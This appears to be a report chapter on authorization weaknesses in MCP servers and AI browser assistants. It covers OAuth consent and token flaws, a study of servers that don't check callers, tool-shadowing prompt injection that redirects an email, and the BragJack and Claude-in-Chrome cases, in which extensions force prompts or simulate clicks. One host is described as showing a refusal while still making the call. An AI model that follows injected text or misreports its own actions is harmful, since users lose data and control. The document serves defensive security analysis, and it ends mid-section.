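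FastMCP, a framework for building MCP applications, had a flaw in how its proxy checked consent. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, says that the proxy did not properly validate the person's consent when it received a code from GitHub. GitHub skips its consent page for clients that a person has already authorised, and the combination made the proxy a confused deputy. GitHub's behaviour was reasonable for an ordinary client, so the fix belonged in FastMCP, and its developers made it in version 3.2.0. OSV rates the severity 8.2 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) dates the disclosure to 31 March.

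The problem extended beyond FastMCP. Obsidian Security's researchers found account-takeover flaws in remote MCP servers at several well-known organisations, and traced them to the proxy acting as both authorization server and shared client.

A consent page can also mislead people if the server registers new clients without sufficient identity checks, because a client may then be able to impersonate a trusted application. The person would see the trusted application's name on the consent page and unknowingly approve a different program. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) sorts the flaws in such servers into nine types and four categories, one of which is registration.

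### Tokens that reach the wrong service

A proxy can avoid the second authorization by accepting a token that the client obtained for the outside service and forwarding it unchanged. MCP's maintainers call this token passthrough, and the specification forbids it. It appeals to developers because they have less to build and one credential seems to identify the requester to both the proxy and the outside service.

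Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a token doesn't show who is presenting it. The outside service may treat a forwarded token as if it came from the MCP server, or as if an earlier service had already validated it. The MCP server may be unable to read the token or tell whom it was issued for. Both services may accept the token without validating it, each relying on the other to have done so.

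Forwarding tokens can also make it harder to trace actions through logs. If someone deletes a set of documents through an MCP server that forwards tokens, the outside service's log may attribute the requests to some party other than that server. The MCP server's log may not help either, because the server cannot distinguish its clients by tokens it cannot read. Rate limits can fail for the same reason if they depend on knowing whom a token was meant for.

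Under the current rules, the client holds one token for the MCP server, and the MCP server holds a separate one from the outside service's authorization server. The MCP server's and outside service's logs therefore each identify the immediate caller correctly. However, the outside service sees the proxy's client ID and the person's account, but not which MCP client made the request. Only the proxy can connect the two tokens, so an investigator needs its record of that connection to trace a request back to the client.

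### Binding a token to one server

An MCP server can reject a token meant for another service only if it can tell which service the token is for (the token's audience). For this, MCP uses the mechanism described in *OAuth Resource Indicators* (Campbell, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8707.

1. The client adds a field named "resource", containing the MCP server's address, to its authorization request and again to its token request.
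2. The authorization server restricts the token to that audience. It can write the audience into the token or report it when the MCP server asks about the token.
3. The MCP server checks that it is the audience, and refuses the token if it is not.

A dishonest server that receives an audience-restricted token cannot use it at another service, because that service will see that the token was issued for a different audience. OAuth's older way of limiting a token, the scope, does not prevent this reuse, because a scope such as "read email" usually describes a kind of access without specifying where the client may use it.

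The standard also lets a client name several servers in one request, which weakens the protection. If S is the set of scopes and T the set of servers, the client is asking for

S × T,

that is, every scope at every server. A client that wants to read a calendar and change an address book would be asking to read and change both. The authorization server should narrow this where it can, but any server that receives the token can still use it at the others. Campbell therefore encourages clients to name one server at a time. The address should also be specific. Where several customers share a host, it should include the part that identifies the customer, or one customer's token may work on another's data.

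MCP clients must send the field whether or not the authorization server supports it, and MCP servers must check the audience. The authorization server between them is the weak point, because Campbell's standard recommends that it restrict the token's audience but doesn't require it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes such a failure in FastMCP's proxy. The client named the right server, but the proxy issued the token for a base address from its own configuration, so a token could be reused across MCP servers.

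A client may have no easy way to notice such a mistake. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server return the name of the resource with the token, so that the client can confirm it is the right one. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026.

Audience checks don't solve the shared client ID problem. The stranger's token names the correct MCP server as its audience, so the server's audience check correctly accepts it. The mistake was issuing the token to that client.

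### Servers on the person's own machine

This applies mainly to servers that a client reaches over a network. Authorization is optional in MCP, but servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules if they use the HTTP transport. Servers that use stdio should not follow those rules, and instead take credentials from their environment (the settings available to the process when it runs).

A stdio server that connects to an outside account may use one stored credential for every call. No token arrives with each call, so the server has no audience or client ID to check. However, the client launched the server, which is arguably better evidence about the immediate caller than a token that somebody could copy.

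For local servers that use HTTP, the guidance recommends requiring an authorization token or using a channel with restricted access, such as a Unix domain socket. A Unix domain socket is a connection point inside the machine that the operating system can close to other accounts. These measures are meant to keep out other programs, so they don't help if the permitted client passes on a request caused by text from a stranger.

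The guidance also says that an application that installs local servers with one click must first show the exact command it will run, in full, and get the person's approval. The application should run the server in a sandbox with little access by default and let the person grant more, for example to a particular directory. The sandbox does more than the approval to contain a confused deputy, because the person approves a program once, before knowing what anyone will ask it to do.

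Some installations add a local proxy that starts servers for the client. The guidance warns that a hostile script that gets into a web-based client can obtain the proxy's authentication token. The proxy checks for the token, but the token does not show which code inside the client is using it, so the proxy treats the script's requests as the client's own and starts programs with the user's permissions.

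### What the July 2026 specification changed

The 28 July revision removed MCP's sessions. Previously, a client and a server began with a handshake, and the client could then link its requests by repeating a session ID. Now each request carries its own protocol details and can go to any copy of the server. For servers that need to keep data between requests, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists handles as the replacement, such as a shopping cart's ID. The guidance recommends storing the data under both the handle and a user ID taken from the verified token, so that one user cannot open another's cart by guessing its handle.

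A related rule lets a server ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files, only while it is processing a request from the client. In announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that every such question would trace back to something users "(or their agent) started". The rule prevents questions unconnected to a client request, but it still allows them when injected text led the agent to make that request.

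The revision also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, the automatic sign-up used in the proxy case, in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents. A client's ID is now the web address of a file in which its publisher lists the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires authorization servers to check that the ID in the file matches the file's address and that the requested redirect address is on the list. Anyone who claims a client ID must therefore control the web domain in that ID or accept the redirect addresses that the domain's owner chose.

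This is better evidence than a name a client chose for itself, but it is weakest for software on a person's own computer. Desktop programs commonly receive codes at a "localhost" address (the same machine), and the file cannot prove which program is listening there. A hostile local program can pass for a well-known one, and the person will see the well-known name. Authorization servers must display the redirect host and should add a warning when a client has only localhost addresses. The warning can make a person cautious, but it doesn't help them identify the program, because the host would be "localhost" for both an honest program and an impostor.

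Separate consent is still needed with the new method. If a proxy presents one fixed ID to the outside service, that service cannot tell the proxy's clients apart, however well each has identified itself to the proxy. The old method remains in use for compatibility. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers may remove it from the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

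Two further changes concern the issuer, meaning the authorization server that produced a code or credential. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that MCP needs them because one MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, some of which it discovered while running, whereas in ordinary OAuth thousands of clients may rely on one server. A hostile server may get the client to send it a code issued by an honest one. In such a mix-up, the client is the confused deputy.

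The client must now record which issuer it expects before it sends the person to sign in. If the response names an issuer, the client must check that the two names match exactly before sending the code anywhere, and stop if they differ. It must also stop if the response contains no name but the authorization server has advertised that it includes one. If the server has advertised nothing and the response contains no name, the client proceeds. The protection depends on honest authorization servers including their names, which the specification recommends and is expected to require in a later revision. Resource indicators do not prevent a mix-up. Neither does PKCE, which uses a secret to tie a code to the client that requested it, because the misled client sends that secret to the hostile server too.

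The other change requires a client to store its registered credentials under the issuer's name, and to register again if the MCP server moves to a different authorization server. Client IDs based on metadata documents are exempt because they are public web addresses that any authorization server can look up.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an analysis for the Agentic AI Foundation, found no fundamentally new authorization concepts in the revision, which applies established OAuth practice to MCP and makes existing trust relationships explicit. That reading seems fair, and it also explains the limits of the changes, since OAuth was designed to control which programs may use an account.

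Little has changed since. The unreleased amendments to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopt a newer draft of the metadata document standard and restore an optional field that the maintainers had dropped by accident. The standard is unfinished, and Parecki and Smith (2026) published another draft of it, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, three weeks before the July revision. The next MCP specification is due on 30 March 2027, which is too early to remove Dynamic Client Registration.

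### What a valid token leaves unrecorded

Suppose the scanned letters are in a cloud folder behind an MCP server, and everyone follows the rules. When a rename request arrives, the server can verify who issued the token, that it is meant for this server, which client and account it belongs to, and that its scope includes changing files. If text in one letter then leads the model to rename unrelated files in the same account, the second request arrives with the same token and passes the same checks. The server can tell from the token whose account is in use and that somebody approved the client's access earlier, but not whether the request follows the user's instructions or the letter's.

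Narrow scopes help a little. MCP's guidance warns that a single broad scope "masks user intent per operation", and recommends that clients start with a small set and ask for more when an operation needs it. Servers should log each increase, which leaves a rough record of what the client was trying to do. But when a client asks for more, it requests

S_previous ∪ S_needed,

so that it keeps the permissions it already had. A scope that the person approved for one step of a long task stays available in later steps. Hardy's compiler had the same trouble with a license that its programmers had granted for statistics.

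Tigera argues that MCP's tokens authenticate the client, not the agent, so two hundred agents behind one host application share one identity. Chains of agents also lose track of who made the original request, as in the invoice case. The specification does not require anyone to record why a call was allowed. Tigera sells a product for these gaps, so it has an interest in making them look large, but its description matches the rules.

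The July revision does standardise the names of fields for distributed tracing, which engineers use to follow a request from the host application through the MCP server to the services behind it. A trace could show an investigator that a particular tool call led to a deletion, but it would not by itself show that the person had approved the call or which sentence in the model's input had prompted it.

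The maintainers acknowledge part of the problem. Model Context Protocol's roadmap of November 2026 states that "MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while callers are increasingly agents acting for someone who isn't present. Model Context Protocol (2026) had already made agent identity and delegation a priority in August, including ways for an agent to pass narrower authority to a sub-agent. Tokens that name both the user and the agent would show more of the chain of delegation. The maintainers are also discussing a way for servers to distinguish clients with a person present from agents running alone. Even if a person is present, though, they may not have asked for the call that the model made after reading the letter.

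## Local tool servers that do not check who is calling

A token can identify a client only if the server requires one. MCP makes authorization optional, and many servers carry out any well-formed call they receive. The resulting weakness, which Huang and colleagues call *caller identity confusion*, occurs when a server authorizes a tool call without tying the authorization to the program that made the call. After a person signs in once for one assistant, other programs can use the same access through the server.

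### Three ways to treat a caller

MCP servers handle authorization in one of three ways:

- **No check.** The server trusts every call.
- **Shared approval.** The server obtains authorization once, stores the credential or the result, and uses it for every later call, whoever makes it.
- **Caller-bound approval.** The server ties an approval to one caller and asks again when a new caller appears.

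Approval keeps callers separate only if it is tied to a specific caller. Huang and colleagues illustrate shared approval with a hypothetical MCP server that Google developed and that can access a resource at Facebook. Facebook reasonably grants this access on the assumption that only Google's agents will use the server. But if the server accepts calls over a network without distinguishing between agents, any agent that can reach it can use Facebook's grant.

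Developers have practical reasons to share approvals. In an ordinary web application, the front end sends the signed-in user's identity with each request. An MCP server receives calls that a language model generated, and the model is often an outside service that can't be relied on to keep or forward the user's identity. An agent on a long task also can't stop for a new sign-in at every step. So developers have the user sign in once and store the result.

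The study assumes that a legitimate user has already authorised the server and that an attacker's agent can send it calls. Its findings depend heavily on the attacker being able to reach the server.

### How the study looked for the weakness

A server may check callers in one tool but not in another, or only at startup, so searching its code for a login function would not show whether it checks every call. Huang and colleagues therefore built MCPAuthChecker, a program that analyses each tool separately.

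1. **Find where each tool starts.** Most programs have a known starting point, such as a main function. An MCP tool call arrives as a message, and each server has its own code for deciding which function should handle it. MCPAuthChecker uses CodeQL, a language for querying source code, to recognise seven ways of registering tools, including lists that a server builds while running.
2. **Follow the paths to sensitive operations.** From each tool's function, the checker traces every other function the tool can reach and how the caller's input moves between them. It marks operations such as running a command, writing a file or contacting an outside service, and looks for an authorization check on the way. It records what kind of credential the check uses, whether the check happens at startup or on every call, and whether it depends on the caller.
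3. **Test the uncertain cases.** Stored authorization changes while a server runs, so the code alone may not show whose approval a check relies on. In these cases the checker starts the server and sends it calls through a proxy. If a sensitive operation succeeds without an authorization prompt or error, the checker concludes that the tool works under the existing approval.

A successful call in the live test shows that the server did not require authorization again, but it does not show that the server ignores who is calling. A server that ties approval to the caller would also accept a second call from the same caller. To tell these two kinds of server apart, the test call has to come from a different caller than the one who signed in, and the paper does not describe such a call.

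### What it found

Huang and colleagues ran the checker on 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from two public collections. They classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure. They were especially concerned about servers for software developers, which make up about two thirds of the collection. They classed 52% of these as insecure.

These two percentages have different bases. The paper's breakdown by category and popularity covers only about 5,400 servers, and 52.7% of those are insecure. Developer tools are therefore about as likely to be insecure as the average server. They are still a greater concern than most because one server often combines several powers, such as running commands and changing files.

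The breakdown also shows which faults are common:

| Finding | Servers | Share of about 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization enforced on each call | 2,554 | 47% |
| No check | 1,279 | 24% |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 | 4% |
| Checks while running that are partial or rely on stored state | 1,639 | 30% |

Some servers have more than one fault, so the insecure rows add up to more than 2,846. A single stored approval, the clearest example of sharing, is the rarest fault in the table. The most common fault is the most loosely defined. Some servers in that row presumably share one user's approval among callers, while others may just have an incomplete check. The 2,846 are better described as servers with weak authorization than as servers shown to confuse one caller with another.

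Popular servers were no more secure than less popular ones. Of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 65% were insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 stars or fewer.

A separate review of 87 popular MCP projects found a much lower rate, with eight (9%) having authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of these flaws, developers had fixed a third, and five were still in private disclosure when Huang and colleagues wrote the paper. The two samples differ, and a flaw had to be more serious to count in this review, but the gap between 9% and the 65% found among the 66 servers suggests that many servers with a suspect pattern do not have a flaw that severe.

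Huang and colleagues also describe what particular servers would allow callers to do. Some servers control the mouse and keyboard without checking who asked. This could defeat other safeguards, since a program that controls the mouse can click a confirmation button. Others sign in to a workplace chat or cloud account at startup and use that account for every caller.

### Error rates and reach

To measure the checker's errors, Huang and colleagues manually reviewed its results for 100 randomly chosen projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. The checker found 94% of the Python tools and all of the JavaScript and TypeScript tools. About 7% of the tools it reported in Python projects and 8% in the other projects were not real tools, though the paper's counts for Python imply closer to 11%.

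The checker found 92.3% of authorization cases in Python and 90.1% in the other languages, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. These figures appear to describe how well it finds existing authorization checks. If so, a missed check makes a safe server look insecure, while a false positive does the opposite. Misses are more frequent, so the errors may somewhat inflate the count of insecure servers. The paper gives no error rate for its final classification of a server, or for the harder task of determining whether a check depends on the caller.

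The larger unknown is how many of these servers an outsider can reach. Huang and colleagues worked from published code and ran tests only on their own machines. That was responsible, but the code does not show how many people use a project or how they have set it up.

Stdio servers take messages only from the program that launched them, and MCP's OAuth rules are not meant for them, so a stdio server with no authentication code may be doing what the specification expects. MCPAuthChecker's proxy gives stdio and network servers the same interface, and the published results do not separate them, so the study can't establish how many of the 1,279 servers without checks strangers can reach. That number would be far below 1,279 if most of them use only stdio, though it would rise if many users have put them behind a network bridge.

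### Whether developers or the protocol are at fault

Huang and colleagues attribute caller identity confusion to developers who fail to tie an authorization to a caller, not to a flaw in the MCP specification. The specification lets servers reuse an authorization but does not dictate who may benefit from it. But they also say that tool calls arrive without any standard, protocol-level notion of who the caller is, so the server never receives an identity that a developer could tie the authorization to.

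This is the basis for the opposing view, that the protocol itself should carry information about the user or agent behind a call. Tigera's complaint that MCP tokens identify the client and not the agent lends some support to this view. In *Trust Me, I'm Local* (2025), the security company Koi says that MCP's transports did not require authentication, so each developer had to add it, and that nearly all left it out, though it gives no count.

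The fix that Huang and colleagues recommend depends on protocol sessions, which MCP removed in its July 2026 revision. A server would open a session when a client first connects, tie the access token, the caller's identity and the connection to that session, and check every later call against it. The paper's sample code also relies on the client's self-reported name, which is poor evidence of who is calling. Under the current rules, a developer would do better to tie stored approvals to the client and user identified in a verified token.

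Both sides seem right about different callers. A network server can require tokens to tell clients apart, and a developer who skips this is responsible for the result. But no server can distinguish two agents that share a client unless the client identifies which agent is calling. A standard field for this would help if the server authenticates the client first. Otherwise, a hostile program could enter another caller's name.

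Huang and colleagues also suggest running servers in sandboxes, as MCP's guidance does, but a sandbox does not help a server identify its caller.

### Why a local address does not identify a caller

Many developers rely on where a call comes from instead of authenticating the caller. A server can listen on a loopback address, often called localhost, which other machines can't contact directly. Accepting every call may then seem safe, on the assumption that only the user's own programs can make one.

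A web browser runs on the user's machine and sends requests on behalf of every site the user visits. In a cross-site request forgery, a page causes the browser to send a request to a service that trusts the browser. The browser is then a confused deputy, because the request comes from the user's machine even though the page that caused it does not.

The MCP Inspector, an official tool for testing MCP servers, has a web interface that runs in the developer's browser and a local proxy that starts servers at the interface's request. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-49596* (13 June 2025) explains that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could make it launch commands. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that the request could come from a public website the developer visited, even if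 the proxy listened only on the local machine. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity at 9.4 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-49596*.

The proxy had permission to start programs because the developer had launched it, and it used that permission on behalf of a website, with no language model involved. The documentation told developers to run the Inspector only on trusted networks, but it gave localhost as an example of one, so following the advice did not protect them.

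Anthropic, which developed the Inspector, learned of the flaw from one researcher on 26 March 2025 and from Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, on 18 April. After Anthropic's fix, the proxy creates a session token by default and requires callers to present it. It also checks the origin header and the host header, which shows the address the browser was trying to reach. The host check matters because an attacker can make a website's name point to the visitor's own machine, so that the browser treats the local service as part of the site.

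A browser sets the origin header itself and does not let a page change it, so the header is good evidence of which website sent a request. But another program on the machine can put any origin in the header. Only the token helps against such a program, and only as long as the program can't read the token.

### Browser extensions and local servers

An extension can run in the background with no page open. Koi's researchers noticed a Chrome extension communicating with an MCP server on the same machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Experts Flag Chrome Extension Using AI Engine* dates their report to 24 April 2025 and names Yuval Ronen as the main author. The magazine calls the extension suspicious but reports that it showed no malicious behaviour.

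Koi's researchers built an extension that, they say, had no special permissions but could use a local file server's tools without authenticating, and then those of a server connected to Slack. The file server handled the extension's requests just as it would have handled requests from the user's AI application.

This confirmed the problem in the servers they tried. It did not establish how many people run such servers, and it applied only to servers with a network port. Chrome normally isolates extensions from the files on a computer. The file server had legitimate access to those files and offered it to anything that could connect, so the extension could use the server as a deputy without breaking Chrome's protection.

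### What browsers now ask before a site contacts the machine

Browsers have since restricted this route for websites. MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, describes three kinds of address: public ones that work from anywhere, local ones on the user's network, and loopback ones on the user's own device. The browser asks the user to allow or deny the request when a public website tries to reach a local or loopback address, or when a site on the local network tries to reach a loopback address. If the site doesn't have a secure connection, the request fails without a prompt.

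Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142. According to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*, the prompt replaced an earlier plan that would have required local devices to opt in to requests from websites. Version 145 split the permission in two, so that a user can let a site contact a printer without letting it contact programs on the computer. After a delay, Chromium scheduled the prompt's extension to WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections, for version 147. Chrome Platform Status lists a further extension, to downloads that continue in the background, for version 154.

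Firefox introduced its restrictions later. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a staged rollout that began with version 151, and Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) say that version 153 turned the restrictions on for all users on 21 July. Version 154 extended them to WebSockets, according to smayya's Mozilla bug report *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*. Microsoft describes a similar prompt in Edge. WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, had not stated a position as of Chromium's last report in March 2026.

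The restrictions still have gaps. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* notes that Chrome does not enforce them when a whole tab navigates to a local address. Android apps that display web pages through the system's built-in component receive the permission automatically. Replying to Aronovich (2025) in *Local network access restrictions*, on Chromium's extensions mailing list, Patrick Kettner wrote that the change does not affect extensions with the correct host permissions, which specify the sites they may contact. An extension without them, like the one in Koi's test, presumably faces more obstacles than it did in April 2025. But many people approve an extension's permissions at installation without considering what else is running on their computer.

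The prompt is also broad. It identifies the website but covers loopback addresses in general, so a user who lets a site connect to one desktop app may also let it contact an MCP server. If the site explicitly passes its permission to an embedded page from another site, the browser records the user's decision under the outer site's name, even though the embedded page makes the request.

A local server still has to check its callers, because the browser's permission only reduces the number of websites that can reach it and does not block other programs on the machine.

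### When one server's description changes a call to another

A server that requires a token, ties each approval to one client and rejects all other clients can still act on a stranger's instructions if they arrive through the permitted client.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examines how this can happen when a user connects several servers to one host application. The host combines all the servers' tool descriptions into one list and sends it to the model with the user's request. Each description is supposed to explain its own tool, but the model reads all of them and may follow a statement in one tool's description when it uses another tool.

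Li and Gao use the term *tool shadowing* for an attack in which one server's tool description changes how a model uses another server's tool. In their test, a user asked an assistant to send an email. A second server offered an unrelated tool whose description contained a false claim about where emails should go. The model called the correct email tool but replaced the user's recipient with an address the attacker chose. The host never called the attacker's tool, so a log of tool calls would show only the email tool.

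Li and Gao tested four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) with up to three models each, and ran every combination five times. The attack worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Only Claude Desktop appeared to check the inputs. It sometimes blocked the call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. The models date from mid-2025, and Li and Gao present the runs as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of its success rate. The findings about the hosts will probably stay relevant longer, because a better model would not make a host check the model's choices.

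The user was unlikely to notice because three of the four hosts hid the details of a call by default. The user would see that the email had gone out but not who had received it. MCP recommends that applications show a call's inputs before sending it, which would help if the user reads them.

If two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor called whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. Cursor acknowledged the report and classed the fault as a functional issue, but it also has security consequences because an email meant for one server's tool could go to another server.

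There is little evidence that attackers were using such descriptions widely. Li and Gao searched four public registries listing more than 52,000 servers in total and flagged 18 with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations. But the search could not extract tools from every server, and it relied on telltale phrases and labels, so it would miss a misleading description written in ordinary language. A description can also change after a user installs the server, because hosts fetch the latest version when they restart and do not check it. Li and Gao found 516 registry entries that pointed to GitHub account names a stranger could claim, and with them control of a server that was harmless when people first reviewed it.

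In the email case, caller-bound approval would not have helped. The call came from the right client, with the right user's token, for an operation the user had requested. Only the recipient was wrong, and an email server has no record of whom its user meant to email. In Rajani and colleagues' terms, this is a value attack. Permission to email only one named recipient would have stopped it, but someone would have had to issue that permission, based on the user's own words, before the model read the other server's description.

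## Browser extensions that give orders to a browser's AI assistant

In Li and Gao's email test, the user had asked to send an email, and a stranger's text changed only the recipient. A browser extension that gains control of the page where a person types to an assistant can write the whole request, and the assistant will receive it as the person's own words.

### What extensions and assistants can do

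An extension adds features to a browser, using permissions that the user grants. One common permission lets an extension change web pages, which is how ad blockers remove advertisements. Another, declarativeNetRequest, lets it change the browser's network traffic, for instance by blocking a request. These are substantial powers, since an extension that can change a webmail page can normally read the mail on it too. But they cover only web content, and don't let an extension open files on the computer or control the browser itself.

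Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* describes Gemini in Chrome as a web app running in a privileged side panel, where it can read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone. Other assistants work through the user's signed-in accounts. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* gives the examples of summarising emails and booking a meeting.

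According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), several of these products share a design. A model on the company's servers decides what to do, and a component in the browser carries it out. A web page connects the two. The component accepts instructions from only one trusted page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet, and identifies its immediate caller by the page's address.

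A page's address is weak evidence of who sent a request, because it shows which site the page came from but not whether all the code running in the page came from that site. Changing pages is one of the main things extensions do. This did little extra harm while a page could do only what ordinary web pages can do. But when browser makers connected the page to a component that could read files or operate other sites, an extension with permission to change the page could also gain the ability to use that component.

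As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the provider's software labels each part of the text before the model receives it. Any message that arrives through the chat page gets the user's label, whether the person or an extension wrote it, and the model has no better evidence than that label of who wrote the message.

### Prompt forcing

In *ThisBash Escape*, Gal Weizman of Forever Security calls the resulting attack *prompt forcing*. By Weizman's definition, the adversary controls an agent's input channel, submits instructions as though they came from the user, and reads the replies to overcome any hesitation by the agent.

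In prompt forcing, the attacker's message is itself the request, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker plants text for the model to come across, and that text usually competes with a real request from the user. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes the difference as giving the agent "its own complete instructions".

Ye and colleagues found that models recognise who is speaking more by writing style than by the labels, which helps explain why planted text can pass for a user's message. A model that followed the labels perfectly should resist many injections, but it would do no better against prompt forcing, because the software attaches the user's label to somebody else's words before the model sees them.

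The attacker can also reply to the assistant. In a later demonstration by Weizman, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package but went ahead after a follow-up message written as if by the user. A cautious model may still refuse a request that looks dangerous regardless of who makes it, but it has no reason to refuse a common request, such as summarising email, that appears to come from the account's owner.

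If signing in counts as authentication, prompt forcing also falls outside the definitions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. The instruction does not count as injection because the session is signed in, and the confused deputy condition does not hold because the user has a right to their own mail. Both definitions apply only if we treat the extension, rather than the user, as making the request, as with the stranger's letter.

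### What BragJack did in five products

Weizman disclosed a set of such attacks in September 2026 under the name BragJack. A single extension design worked against the assistants in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon, and against Claude in Chrome, which is itself an extension. In *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, Loupia (2026) compares the permissions the extension needed to those people usually give an ad blocker. These permissions let the extension run its own code in the trusted page, and the assistant treated that code as the vendor's.

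Forever Security demonstrated different effects in each product:

| Product | What the extension gained | CVE and severity | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 out of 10 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 out of 10 | $5,000 |
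| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None | $600 |

The table contains two kinds of confused deputy. In Chrome, the deputy was the browser component. The extension gained access to files and the camera but did not control the AI agent, so it apparently used the panel's own functions without having to get the model to do anything. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the deputy was the agent, which followed the extension's directions using the access it had for its user. Comet had both problems. Perplexity designed it around an agent with broad powers, and the researchers considered it the worst case.

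The Chrome finding was the oldest. The flaw let an extension alter the Gemini site when the site loaded inside Chrome's privileged panel, and so gain the panel's powers. Extensions could already alter the site in an ordinary tab, as Malwarebytes points out. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed the flaw to Google, which fixed it in version 143.0.7499.192, released in early January 2026. Weizman described it publicly in March under the name GlicJack.

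Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic paid bounties for the reports on their products, which suggests that they accepted the reports as valid but doesn't show that they have released fixes. *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026), published on 22 September by the Japanese software site 窓の杜, reassured readers about Chrome and Edge only.

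The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in them because it sells security products and argues that businesses need to govern extensions and AI agents. The reporting also has small discrepancies. The Hacker News writes that the extension reached each assistant "with a single click", while Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. The company put its total bounties at about $20,000, but the separate figures add up to $20,500. None of this casts much doubt on the main result, which two vendors confirmed by fixing their products. All five attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers did not report any use against real victims.

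The bounties are a poor guide to severity. Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic for what the table describes as the same effect. The gap may only reflect the companies' different bounty scales, or the companies may disagree about how much an extension gains by controlling an agent.

### Manifold Security's findings on Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome had already had trouble distinguishing its user from other software. In May 2026 the browser security company LayerX described a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. According to CyberScoop, it let any other extension, even one without special permissions, give Claude hidden instructions.

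Anthropic responded that month by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, where previously they could submit any prompt. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also added checks to stop remote commands when the extension ran in its standard mode. LayerX objected that these checks depended on the mode, which an attacker could change without the user being asked.

Manifold Security, another security company, then found that the restricted route still accepted requests from the wrong party. It reported two flaws through Anthropic's bug bounty programme on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, according to TechRadar. Manifold published its findings in July. Both flaws were still present in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, the eighth version since the report.

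One flaw in the Claude extension let other extensions start tasks by simulating a user's click. The Claude extension offered nine predefined tasks, which a user could start by clicking on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether each click came from the user or a script, but Manifold's researcher Ax Sharma found that the Claude extension did not check this mark. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) lists Gmail messages, Google Docs documents and calendar data among the data an attacker could read this way.

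The fixed list of tasks was an improvement because it stopped the attacker from writing the request, and that freedom is most of what makes prompt forcing dangerous. The attacker could still choose among the nine tasks, all written by Anthropic, which is close to what Rajani and colleagues call implicit influence. Each task was presumably harmless when the user wanted it, but it was a mistake to treat a click on the page as proof that the user wanted it.

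By default, the extension asks the user to approve a task before carrying it out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a forged request still reached this approval prompt, but ran without one when the "Act without asking" setting was on. The severity score therefore rises from 7.7 out of 10 by default to 9.6 with automatic execution.

Unlike the click, the approval box provides some evidence that the person started the task, because someone who didn't start it has a chance to notice the box. The box works less well if the person has just asked Claude for something similar and expects one to appear. It also has to be somewhere other extensions can't operate it. In Weizman's later demonstration, the approval buttons were part of the web page, and the extension clicked them itself.

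The Hacker News examined the code of version 1.0.80 and confirmed that both mechanisms were still there. It found no patch as of 14 July and advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and review any extension that can read or change data on claude.ai. Anthropic acknowledged the flaw and was tracking it as part of a broader issue, according to OffSeq Threat Radar's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious extensions trigger AI actions* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

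Manifold's click flaw seems to be part of a wider problem. Checking the mark on each click would stop simulated clicks, but parties other than Anthropic and the user could still affect the claude.ai page. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes the underlying fault as an inability to reliably distinguish a user asking for help from a malicious script asking on the user's behalf. That description fits ClaudeBleed, the click flaw and BragJack equally well, though each reached the assistant by a different route.

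### Whether the extension had already won

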